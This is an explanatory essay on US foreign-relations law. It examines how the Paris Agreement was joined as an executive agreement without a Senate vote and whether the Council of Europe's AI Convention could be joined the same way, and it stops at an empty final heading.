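# The Paris Agreement's executive-agreement route and whether the United States could join AI treaties without the Senate

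## How can the United States join an international agreement without a Senate vote?

The Paris Agreement is a 2015 climate accord in which nearly every country promised to set targets for its own greenhouse gas emissions and to report on them. President Barack Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without a Senate vote, although the US Constitution lets a president make treaties only if two thirds of the senators present agree. A similar choice now arises with the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a binding agreement on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing did not make it a party, and it had not ratified the convention by June 2026. Whether a president could ratify it without the Senate depends on long-established US law and practice.

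Some of the confusion comes from the word "treaty", which in international law means any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, and call the rest executive agreements. Both kinds have the same status under international law, according to a 2026 draft of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US foreign relations law, posted on The ALI Adviser. The Paris Agreement is therefore a treaty under international law but an executive agreement in American legal usage.

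The Constitution describes only the Senate route, but Article I hints that others exist. It forbids the individual US states to enter any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" but allows them an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The clause is about the states, so it proves little about presidents. Practice has mattered more. In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the federal government made 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989, it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count repeated in the draft Restatement, so about 94 percent of the total fell outside Article II. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) gives nearly the same share for the late 1930s to January 2017. Presidents have also been sending the Senate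 fewer treaties, from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to about five a year under Barack Obama and five in total during Donald Trump's first three and a half years.

This count gives a postal arrangement the same weight as a military alliance, and many of the agreements are routine. Presidents also did not make most of them on their own authority. Of the agreements reached between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on treaties and 5.5 percent on the president's powers alone.

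### The routes

An Article II treaty requires the longest process. The executive branch negotiates and signs a text, and the president sends it to the Senate. If two thirds of the senators present give their advice and consent, the president, not the Senate, can then ratify the treaty. Senators can attach conditions to their consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, followed this process.

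A treaty that binds the United States internationally is not always enforceable in American courts. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress, that a "self-executing" provision takes effect immediately as domestic law. It has the same rank as a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution. A provision that is not self-executing still binds the country internationally, but courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The same distinction applies to executive agreements.

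A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary act of Congress instead of a two-thirds Senate vote, so a simple majority in each house is enough. Congress can act before or after the negotiation. It first gave advance permission in 1792, when it authorised the Postmaster General to arrange the exchange of mail with other countries. More recently, the CLOUD Act of 2018 authorises data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. Congress acted after the negotiations for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and its successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, when both houses received the finished texts. Advance permission lets the president put an agreement into force before any legislator has read it. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) estimated that agreements of this type made up roughly 80 percent of all US international legal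 commitments.

Either version binds the United States under international law as fully as an Article II treaty. US courts can apply its self-executing terms and any legislation Congress passes to implement it. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether this kind of agreement is constitutional, and scholars have debated the question since the 1940s. Laurence Tribe argues that significant agreements must go to the Senate, while Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argue that practice since the Second World War has made these agreements interchangeable with treaties.

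The president can also conclude an agreement under the authority of an earlier treaty that the Senate approved, without another vote. The United States acquired its naval base at Guantanamo Bay through an executive agreement that rested on a 1903 treaty with Cuba. These agreements are binding under international law, and US courts can apply them too. In *Wilson v. Girard* (1957), the Supreme Court gave effect to an arrangement made under the US security treaty with Japan. Disputes tend to be about whether the earlier treaty authorizes as much as the president claims.

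The president can make a sole executive agreement without anyone else's approval. It rests on powers that the Constitution gives the president, such as commanding the armed forces or recognising foreign governments. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War is an example. Sole executive agreements also bind the United States internationally, and the Supreme Court has let them override state law. Under State Department rules, however, they may not conflict with legislation that Congress has validly passed.

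Presidents can avoid these requirements by making non-binding commitments. A non-binding instrument, such as the Helsinki Accords that 35 countries signed in 1975, creates no obligation under international law, and courts cannot enforce it. Governments may still face political consequences for ignoring one. The executive branch claims that it can make these commitments without Congress, but members of Congress have disputed the extent of that power, especially when troops are involved. According to Nixon (2026) in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, when the State Department reported its recent non-binding instruments to Congress, it justified them all by citing the president's Article II authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs.

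### How courts test a president's authority

Every executive agreement needs a basis in US law, which can be the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or some combination of them. A clear statute leaves little room for dispute, but the President's authority is harder to establish when Congress has said nothing or has been vague.

Lawyers then begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. In a separate opinion that later courts adopted as the working test, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

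1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its "maximum".
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. The act falls in a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share the power or where nobody is sure who holds it.
3. Congress has forbidden it. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the Constitution gives that power to the president exclusively.

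A data-sharing agreement under the CLOUD Act is clearly at the top of this list. An agreement that a statute prohibited would be at the bottom, where presidents almost never win. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) identifies one apparent exception, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), about the power to recognise foreign states. Most disputed agreements fall in the middle, where Jackson's test helps least.

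The Court's decisions on particular agreements clarify some of that middle ground, and two of them predate *Youngstown*. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union, which as part of the deal assigned to the United States certain property claims arising from its nationalisations. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Court held that this deal had not needed the Senate, because the recognition and the claims were "all parts of one transaction". *United States v. Pink* (1942) confirmed the point. In both cases the agreement prevailed over state law. The cases are good authority for a president who attaches an agreement to a power that the office already holds, but much weaker authority for one who has no such power to rely on.

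*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) went further. President Jimmy Carter had made an agreement with Iran to free the American hostages in Tehran, and President Ronald Reagan suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts to carry it out. The Court upheld the suspension even though it found that none of the statutes the government relied on specifically authorised it. Presidents had long settled foreign claims by executive agreement, and Congress had known about the practice and passed related laws without objecting. The justices treated that history as implied approval. They also applied Jackson's three categories less rigidly, describing them as points along a spectrum.

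The Court stressed from the start that this decision was narrow, and it limited the precedent further in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of Mexican prisoners who had not received the consular help that a treaty promised them, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. The international judgment bound the United States under international law, but it was not domestic law that Texas courts had to apply, and the president could not make it so by memorandum. The Court also described the president's power to settle international claims, which its earlier cases had upheld, as "narrow and strictly limited" and tied it to a particularly long record of congressional acquiescence.

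*Medellín* makes *Dames & Moore* a weak legal basis for a president who wants to make a new kind of agreement in a new field, where there can be no long practice that Congress has accepted, although *Medellín* did not concern an executive agreement.

No court has decided which agreements must go to the Senate. Challenges usually fail before a court reaches the question. For example, opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been an Article II treaty, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question, which judges could not decide.

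### The State Department's checklist

In practice, then, the executive branch's own lawyers make the choice. They do it through the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 department circular. An official who wants to negotiate or sign an agreement must send up a request with a memorandum of law, and that memorandum has to discuss the legal authority for the form of agreement it recommends. Serious doubts about the form go to the department's Legal Adviser and, if they persist, to the Secretary of State. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the manual chapter that sets out the procedure, lists eight factors:

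1. how far the agreement "involves commitments or risks affecting the nation as a whole";
2. whether its makers intend it "to affect state laws";
3. whether it can take effect without "subsequent legislation by the Congress";
4. past US practice with similar agreements;
5. whether Congress would rather have "a particular type of agreement";
6. how formal the government wants the commitment to be;
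7. the proposed duration, the need for speed, and the desirability of "a routine or short-term agreement";
8. general international practice with similar agreements.

The manual does not weight the factors, and they can easily conflict. An agreement might need no new legislation, which favours the executive route, but cover a subject that has usually gone to the Senate. Mulligan's list of such subjects includes mutual defence, extradition, arms control, taxation and human rights. Congress's preference is one of the eight factors, and officials consult its leaders and committees "as may be appropriate".

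The factors guide the executive branch but do not bind courts. CustomsMobile's *Purpose and application* reproduces the companion federal regulation, which says that an agreement remains valid even if the State Department departs from its procedures, and that the departure gives nobody a right to sue. Officials have at times skipped the paperwork, as when the department prepared no Circular 175 memorandum for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a contentious 2011 pact on enforcing intellectual property rights.

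### Agreements that fit the law but lack a mandate

ACTA also showed that the usual list of routes is incomplete. The US Trade Representative's office first suggested that the president could join it as a sole executive agreement. Senator Ron Wyden and a number of law professors objected because the president has little independent power over intellectual property. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, argued instead that the president could join because existing statutes already let the government do everything ACTA required, and Congress had called on the executive to work with other countries on enforcement standards.

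In *Executive Agreements Plus*, Bodansky and Spiro (2016) call this kind of agreement an "executive agreement+". It falls between a congressional-executive agreement and a sole executive agreement because Congress has supported it through its actions but has not specifically authorised it. The president does not rely on independent constitutional power over the subject. The agreement complements existing federal law, extends it to a cross-border problem, and requires no new statute. Bodansky and Spiro count the Paris Agreement as one and argue that such agreements have a long, overlooked history.

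The theory is appealing because if an agency may already regulate mercury, it seems odd that the president could not promise other countries that the agency will do so. *Dames & Moore* also helps the theory, because the Court said that a lack of specific permission from Congress does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy.

Hathaway and colleagues object that every act of the federal government needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and that an agreement's consistency with existing law does not provide that authority. In their view, the theory treats Congress's silence as consent. Having a power also differs in practice from promising to use it. An agency that controls mercury under a statute can stop if Congress repeals the statute. But if the president has bound the country by agreement to control mercury, the same repeal puts the United States in breach, a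 risk Congress never voted to take on.

The record so far contradicts the argument supporters could make that Congress has accepted the practice over time, as it did with claims settlements. Hathaway and colleagues sued for the memoranda that the State Department sends to Congress with its executive agreements, and obtained 5,689 of them, covering 1989 to 2017. They then looked for memoranda on the agreements that Bodansky and Spiro had offered as examples. In every one they found, the department cited statutes or treaties as its authority and did not rely on consistency with domestic law, so Congress can hardly have accepted that theory when nobody had presented it. Bodansky and Spiro concede that the practice is "not yet constitutionally entrenched".

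However, the same memoranda make the critics' position harder to defend. Fewer than half cited a source that gave clear and express authority to conclude a binding agreement, and almost a fifth cited nothing that, in the researchers' judgement, supported one. Much ordinary practice therefore already relies on authority that Congress may be taken to have implied. In *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority*, a reply to Bodansky and Spiro, Wirth (2021) treats their examples as agreements that rest on statutes which do not expressly mention international agreements, and points to earlier ones on air pollution.

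The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which the United States joined in 2013 without a Senate vote, shows how small the difference can be between an agreement that complements existing law and one that a statute authorizes. The government said publicly that the convention complemented domestic measures and that existing law was enough to carry it out, which is close to the Bodansky and Spiro theory. Its memorandum to Congress cited, among other things, a 1969 environmental statute that directs federal agencies to support international cooperation. Hathaway and colleagues, who reject the theory, thought this statute offered at least plausible authority.

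## How did the United States join the Paris Agreement, and was it lawful?

Nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, at the annual conference of the parties to the UNFCCC, the 1992 climate treaty. The United States signed it on 22 April 2016 and deposited its instrument of acceptance, the document that made it a party, on 3 September. The agreement entered into force on 4 November. President Obama did not ask either house of Congress to approve it. In August 2016 the White House told reporters that Paris "is an executive agreement", like dozens before it. In its report to Congress, the administration cited several legal authorities, including the UNFCCC, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2020), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

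No court has decided whether Obama could lawfully join the Paris Agreement without the Senate. The stronger argument is that he could, but it depends heavily on what the negotiators kept out of the text.

### How the negotiators avoided a Senate vote

In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that bound rich countries to cut emissions without also committing developing ones, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the resolution, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), applied those conditions to the coming Kyoto Protocol and any later agreement. Bill Clinton's administration signed Kyoto anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

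Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would host the Paris conference, told African delegates in June 2015 that they needed a formula that worked "without going to Congress", because Congress would refuse. *Paris Climate Promise* (Groves 2016), testimony to a House committee by a fellow of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes the remark as evidence of a plan to evade the Senate.

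New Zealand had already suggested a formula, and State Department records published by the National Security Archive show American negotiators discussing it as a "hybrid". Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, explained in a speech at Yale in October 2014 that countries would have a legal duty to submit a plan for reducing emissions and to follow rules on accounting, reporting and review, but the content of the plan would not be legally binding. A year later the State Department told the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was "not seeking an agreement in which parties take on legally binding emissions targets".

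Wirth (2016), in *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code*, reports that governments had long understood that calling the new agreement a "protocol", as at Kyoto, would complicate American participation. The European Union and Norway had offered binding targets, but the American preference for non-binding ones prevailed. The constitutional difficulty also helped the United States bargain. According to *Foreign Relations Law as a Bargaining Tool*, the Obama administration cited its domestic treaty-making rules as a reason for other countries to accept non-binding terms on emissions.

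The resulting text, Article 4.2, requires each country to "prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions that it intends to achieve". These contributions are the national targets, and the US one was to cut emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. The article also requires countries to pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting their targets. A country must therefore have a target, report on it and make an effort to meet it. But because the article refers to targets that a country "intends" to achieve, missing one does not breach the agreement.

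The last dispute was over a verb in Article 4.4. The final draft said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". In a treaty, "shall" creates a legal duty, while "should" expresses an expectation. John Kerry, the secretary of state, refused to accept "shall" and recalled saying, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The organisers treated the word as a typographical error, and the adopted text reads "should".

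Wirth suggests that one reason for the American alarm was that no statute clearly allowed the president to impose an emissions target on the whole economy. The government had calculated its target from separate measures for cars, power plants and other sources, which might already have been close to the most that existing law could deliver. A binding promise to "continue" could have exceeded the president's authority. Wirth also thinks the delegation may have been too cautious, since "undertaking" a target can mean attempting it as well as promising it.

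### The legal case in four steps

Seven months before the conference, Bodansky (2015), in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, described the kind of agreement that a president could join alone on "relatively firm legal ground". It would elaborate the UNFCCC and need no new legislation. Its binding parts would be procedural, with no binding cap on emissions and no new binding duty to pay. The Paris text follows that description closely, and the case for Obama's action runs as follows:

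1. The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992.
2. The binding duties in the Paris Agreement elaborate duties that the UNFCCC already contained.
3. Existing statutes, chiefly the Clean Air Act, let the government carry out those duties.
4. A president may join an agreement on that footing, and can also draw on the constitutional power to communicate with foreign governments.

Supporters weighted these steps differently. The Center for American Progress (2015), a liberal think tank, based its case on the Senate's consent to the UNFCCC and the president's foreign affairs power, and treated consistency with existing statutes as a supplement. That argument is less vulnerable to Hathaway and colleagues' objection that an agreement's consistency with existing law does not give the president authority to join it.

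### What the UNFCCC already required

The UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement overlap heavily. The UNFCCC requires its parties to publish inventories of their emissions, draw up and regularly update national programmes for limiting them, and report on what they have done. It also lets the conference of the parties review their performance. Paris turns the national programmes into a cycle of new targets every five years and adds common rules for reporting and accounting. Wirth (2016), in *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, adds that a president could agree to much of this even without the UNFCCC, because exchanging information with other governments is part of the president's job. A 1980 executive agreement with Canada on acid rain did something similar.

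The duty to pursue domestic measures is harder to call procedural. Bodansky had warned that a commitment to implement the national target through domestic law would arguably need approval from the Senate or Congress, since the American target was not itself part of US law. The adopted wording is weaker because it requires effort towards the target but leaves the choice of measures open. The UNFCCC had also committed the United States to "adopt national policies" that limit its emissions. Still, of the provisions in the Paris Agreement, this duty comes closest to the kind of commitment Bodansky warned about.

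Groves objects most forcefully to the funding provisions. Article 9.1 requires developed countries to provide funds to developing ones, only Congress can appropriate those funds, and the conference set a goal of at least $100 billion a year from all donors together. But Article 9.1 describes the duty as "in continuation of their existing obligations" under the UNFCCC, a phrase Groves omits when quoting it. The $100 billion figure is in the conference's accompanying decision, which is not binding. When the first Bush administration asked the Senate to approve the UNFCCC, it acknowledged that the funding provisions would need appropriations from time to time, and Congress kept the same power to refuse funds under the Paris Agreement.

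### The promise of 1992

Groves also accuses Obama of breaking a promise. While the Senate was considering the UNFCCC in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee asked the Bush administration in writing what would happen to a later protocol "containing targets and timetables". The administration replied that it "would expect such a protocol to be submitted to the Senate".

The committee took a firmer position in its own report, in a passage reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010). It wrote that if the UNFCCC's members later decided "to adopt targets and timetables", the United States could not ratify the resulting agreement until the Senate had consented. It added that the Senate would also have to consent if the executive branch chose to "reinterpret the Convention to apply legally binding targets and timetables", because this would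 alter the "shared understanding" between the Senate and the executive branch.

Groves points out that the committee's first sentence makes no exception for non-binding targets. He argues that the Paris Agreement contains the national targets because it refers to them throughout, even though each country submits its own separately. This is a reasonable reading based on the wording of the committee's sentence alone.

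The rest of the record supports a narrower reading, in which only binding targets had to return to the Senate. In the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the transcript of the floor debate, Senator Mitch McConnell explained that he had feared the executive would interpret the treaty "to bind the United States to targets and timetables". He supported it after the committee's chairman assured him that any such commitment would come back to the Senate. The UNFCCC also contained a non-binding aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which the Senate approved in the same vote. Senators who accepted that voluntary target were probably not demanding a new vote on every later one.

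Wirth and Bodansky both think the promise did not bind later presidents. Wirth argues that the committee expressed a preference, which the full Senate could have made a formal condition of its consent but did not. Bodansky thought the promise would still have been a good reason to go to the Senate if Paris had contained binding limits. The administration had also qualified its promise in 1992, saying that the treatment of any protocol "would depend on its subject matter".

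The Congressional Research Service took such assurances more seriously. It cited a 1988 federal district court decision that the executive must stand by what it tells the Senate about a treaty and respect even informal conditions. Obama's defenders therefore have a stronger argument if they say he kept the promise, because the Paris targets were not binding, than if they say he was free to ignore it.

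### The Clean Air Act

In the Congressional Research Service's view, the UNFCCC gave the executive no independent power to restrict emissions from industry, so that power had to come from statutes. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate greenhouse gases. The agency then set standards for vehicles, and in August 2015 it issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut emissions from power plants to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030.

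Other statutes referred directly to international action. The Global Climate Protection Act of 1987 called for "vigorous efforts to achieve international cooperation" on climate change. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act authorises federal action against pollution that harms other countries, if those countries give the United States similar protection. Bodansky uses both to argue that Congress had encouraged an agreement, although neither expressly authorised this one.

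The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan on 9 February 2016, two months before the United States signed the Paris Agreement. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Clean Air Act did not allow the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants in the way the plan did. These decisions did limited damage to the legal case for joining without the Senate, because the United States had promised other countries that it would set a target, pursue measures and report, and it could do those things without the plan.

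The plan's failure is relevant to a disagreement between the two main defenders of the executive route. Wirth (2015), in *The International and Domestic Law of Climate Change*, argued that existing law could have supported even a binding promise to cut emissions, though analysts at the time disagreed about whether the available measures would add up to the American target. Bodansky doubted that the president had the authority to adopt a national cap at all, and thought that accepting one internationally without a vote would go beyond past practice. Bodansky's caution looks better in hindsight, because a binding target would have left the United States relying on a regulation that the Court later rejected.

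### Mercury as a precedent

The closest precedent for Paris is the Minamata Convention, a mercury agreement that the United States had joined under existing law. Joining Minamata was in one respect bolder than joining Paris, because Minamata contains detailed binding commitments about domestic policy. According to Bodansky, Congress did not react. Wirth adds that when the Supreme Court set aside EPA's mercury rules for power plants in 2015, nobody seems to have questioned whether the country could still meet its obligations under the convention.

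As with Minamata, presidents had joined a 1991 air quality agreement with Canada and several protocols to a European-led convention on long-range air pollution without a Senate vote. In each case, the United States promised other countries what its own law already provided. But US law had no equivalent of the Paris target, so Minamata is a good precedent for the Paris Agreement only because the target was not binding.

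Congress also took far more interest in climate change than in mercury. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mike Kelly introduced a resolution calling on Obama to submit the Paris Agreement to the Senate and urging Congress to withhold climate funding until he did. By February 2016 it had 33 co-sponsors in the Senate and 74 in the House, a substantial protest but well short of a majority in either. It is therefore hard to claim that Congress quietly accepted what Obama was doing. But Congress had not forbidden it either, so in Justice Jackson's terms Paris was at worst in the "zone of twilight".

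### Sourgens's alternative

Sourgens (2019), in *The Paris Paradigm*, describes the Paris Agreement as a network in which national regulators make commitments to one another. Sourgens rejects the idea that it is only a set of procedures, because a new president could then discard the national target at will, which is not what other governments thought they had obtained. Sourgens argues that when Congress gave the executive the power to regulate emissions, it implicitly gave it the power to promise other countries that it would do so. On this view, the president must act in good faith and promise only what an agency can reasonably do under its statute. Once other countries rely on the promise, it can become binding, and agencies would then have to interpret their statutes, where possible, in a way that keeps the promise.

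This would make the American target much harder to abandon, but it would also weaken the usual defence of how the United States joined. The administration had told the Senate that it was not accepting binding targets. If a target can become binding because others rely on it, the committee's 1992 warning applies far more directly. Anyone defending the theory also has to answer Hathaway and colleagues, who deny that a power to regulate includes a power to bind the country to keep regulating.

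### Applying the Circular 175 factors

The State Department's eight factors for choosing the form of an agreement are less favourable to Obama than the constitutional argument is.

| Factor | Points towards the Senate | Points towards an executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| National commitments or risks | The target covers the whole economy | The binding duties are mostly to plan and report |
| Effect on state laws | The Clean Power Plan required states to draw up plans | The plan rested on the Clean Air Act, and Paris itself requires no change to state law |
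| Need for new legislation | Only Congress can provide climate funds | Reporting needs no new law, and the funding duty predates Paris |
| Past US practice | The Senate approved the UNFCCC and treaties on endangered species, ship pollution and the ozone layer | Presidents joined Minamata and several air pollution agreements alone |
| Preference of Congress | The 1992 committee report and many senators favoured a vote | The resolution demanding one had only minority support |
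| Formality | It has 29 articles, with clauses on ratification and withdrawal | Minamata is a formal convention too |
| Duration and urgency | It has no end date, and talks took four years | A later president can withdraw |
| International practice | Countries made earlier climate agreements as binding treaties | Paris also binds internationally, whichever route a country uses at home |

The agreement's scope, formality and duration, along with past practice and Congress's preference, all lean towards seeking Senate approval. The lack of any need for new legislation leans the other way, and the remaining two factors are largely inconclusive. *Obama's Plan to Avoid Senate Review of the Paris Protocol* (Groves, 2015), written before the conference met, also counted at least five factors in favour of Senate approval. Groves claimed after the conference that nearly all the factors favoured it,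 but that later count rests partly on a mistake. He told Congress that Article 4.4 "obligated" the United States to undertake economy-wide targets, whereas the adopted text uses "should".

Most of the factors point toward a Senate vote, but they are only a guide, so this does not make the executive route unlawful. They do suggest that a more cautious administration, or one with a friendlier Senate, would have asked for a vote.

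Nobody outside the government can check how the State Department's lawyers weighed them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sued for the department's legal memorandum on Paris, but a federal district court let the department withhold it in September 2020, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. U.S. Department of State*. A second group lost a similar case in June 2023, according to ELR's *Energy Policy Advocates v. United States Department of State* (2023). Both cases were about access to government records, so neither judge had to decide whether Obama needed the Senate's consent.

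A direct challenge in court would have faced serious obstacles. A court might have called the choice of form a political question, as one did with NAFTA. A company or private citizen would have struggled to show an injury, because any harm would have come from EPA's regulations and not from the agreement. Members of Congress would have faced *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court sharply limited their ability to sue over a loss of legislative power. Bodansky did not think judicial review was entirely ruled out, since the Supreme Court had recently agreed to decide a dispute between Congress and the president over passports. But even if the government had lost in court, the United States would probably still have been bound by the agreement. Under international law, a country can get out of a treaty because its leader lacked authority to join only if the violation of its domestic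 law was "manifest", and American law on executive agreements is too unsettled for a violation to meet that standard.

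## Could the United States join the Council of Europe's AI Convention the same way?

A president could make a reasonable case for joining the AI Convention without the Senate, but it would be weaker than Obama's case for joining the Paris Agreement. The convention gives countries so much choice over how to comply that the United States might need no new law. However, the Senate has never approved a treaty that could support joining the convention the way the UNFCCC supported joining Paris.

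Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In its announcement that day, the US State Department (2024) called it an "international treaty" and did not mention the Senate. That wording doesn't establish whether the convention needs Senate approval, because "treaty" in the international sense includes executive agreements. The legal scholars who debated the Paris Agreement wrote before the convention existed, so their reasoning applies to it only by analogy.

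### What the convention requires

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. Under many of its articles, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures towards aims such as protecting privacy (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must therefore have measures, but they largely decide what those measures are.

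| Article | What a party must do | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(a) | Apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them | How strict to be, given the severity and likelihood of harm |
| 3(1)(b) | Address the risks from other companies' AI | Whether to apply the convention's own rules to them or take "other appropriate measures" |
| 14 | Provide remedies for human rights violations, and give affected people enough information to contest decisions | Which systems affect rights "significantly" enough to trigger the information duties |
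| 15 | Provide procedural safeguards, and try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI | When a notice is appropriate |
| 16 | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and consider whether any uses need a ban | When to require testing before release, and which uses are unacceptable |
| 24 | Report on its measures within two years, then periodically | Little, since the parties jointly set the format |
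| 26 | Give one or more independent bodies the power and resources to oversee compliance | Whether to use existing bodies |

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with rights. A president who joined would therefore be promising very little about military or intelligence AI, or about most laboratory work.

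Joining would not expose the United States to an international court either. Parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the conference of the parties can only make recommendations about what the convention means.

### Terms that suit the United States

The United States took part in the negotiations as one of eleven observer states from outside the Council of Europe. According to press reports from the talks, it pushed to limit the convention to public bodies and let countries opt in to rules for companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. Article 3 is a compromise that requires every party to address private AI but lets each choose how.

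Under the official explanatory report, reproduced in Rotenberg's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), a party can meet this duty through "administrative and voluntary measures" without new legislation. Each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the convention's rules to companies or take other measures. Norway chose to apply the rules, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists no American declaration, so the United States would have to choose when it ratified, though it could change its choice later.

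The word "maintain" also helps because, according to the explanatory report, a party can satisfy the convention by keeping an existing measure instead of adopting a new one. For example, a party can rely on general laws against discrimination, even if those laws never mention AI.

The convention's definition of a public authority includes states and cities, which the federal government cannot always direct. Article 33 therefore lets a federal country limit its obligations to fit its constitutional division of powers, provided that it applies the convention to its national government and encourages its states to follow. The convention allows no other reservations, so senators could not add their own if it went to the Senate, though they could still attach statements of how they understood the convention.

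Article 18, on children and people with disabilities, refers to each party's domestic law as well as to its treaties. The drafters added the reference to domestic law for countries that had not ratified the UN conventions on those two subjects, and the United States has ratified neither.

These terms make it much easier for the United States to join under existing law. But some of the readings that most support this route come from the explanatory report, which the Council of Europe does not treat as an authoritative interpretation, so another government could read the convention more strictly.

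### Where the convention stands

The convention is not yet in force. It will take effect just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June. Bosnia and Herzegovina was the second to ratify, on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). As of 26 November, the Council of Europe's list for that month showed no further action on the convention.

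The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so Bosnia's ratification is the only one that counts towards the three required from member states. If the three ratifications still needed all arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Some websites nevertheless report that the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives a start date of 1 November 2025 and lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that, as of October 2026, Britain and Norway had signed but not ratified, and it has no separate entry for France. The United States had also signed but not ratified.

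The convention is open to "ratification, acceptance or approval", and Obama joined the Paris Agreement with an instrument of acceptance. The convention's joining procedure therefore doesn't require a Senate vote, but US law makes it difficult to join without one.

### The missing parent treaty

The AI Convention has no underlying treaty equivalent to the UNFCCC. It is the first binding international agreement of its kind, and the United States is not a member of the Council of Europe, which produced it.

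The convention's structure is closer to that of the UNFCCC than to that of the Paris Agreement. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), an article from a University of North Carolina law journal, cites a definition of a framework treaty as a binding agreement that sets "broad commitments" and leaves the details to national laws or other instruments. The AI Convention's preamble anticipates further agreements on specific issues. A president who followed the climate precedent closely would send this framework to the Senate and then consider joining the later agreements without Senate approval.

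The best substitute for a parent treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty that the United States ratified in 1992 with the Senate's consent. It protects privacy, equality before the law and the right to vote, and requires governments to provide remedies when they violate rights. The AI Convention's preamble refers to it, and the explanatory report uses it to define a violation of human rights. The drafters wrote that they did not intend any provision "to create new human rights or human rights obligations". On that reading, the United States would mainly be promising that its agencies' use of AI will respect rights it already recognises.

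That argument works for the convention's general principles, but less well for its practical requirements. The ICCPR does not require governments to manage the risks of a computer system throughout its life, document how it works or tell people that they are talking to a machine. The convention's explanatory report describes some of the duties in Article 14 as "specific new obligations". By contrast, the UNFCCC already required the plans, inventories and reports that the Paris Agreement later developed.

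When the Senate approved the ICCPR, it also limited the covenant's domestic effect. It declared that the main articles were not self-executing and recorded an understanding that state governments would carry out the parts within their own jurisdiction. Supporters of the executive route could answer that the UNFCCC gave presidents no new regulatory power either. Still, senators who limited the covenant so carefully are unlikely to have meant it as permission for new agreements. The ICCPR is useful supporting evidence for the executive route, but it is not enough on its own.

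### Is existing US law enough?

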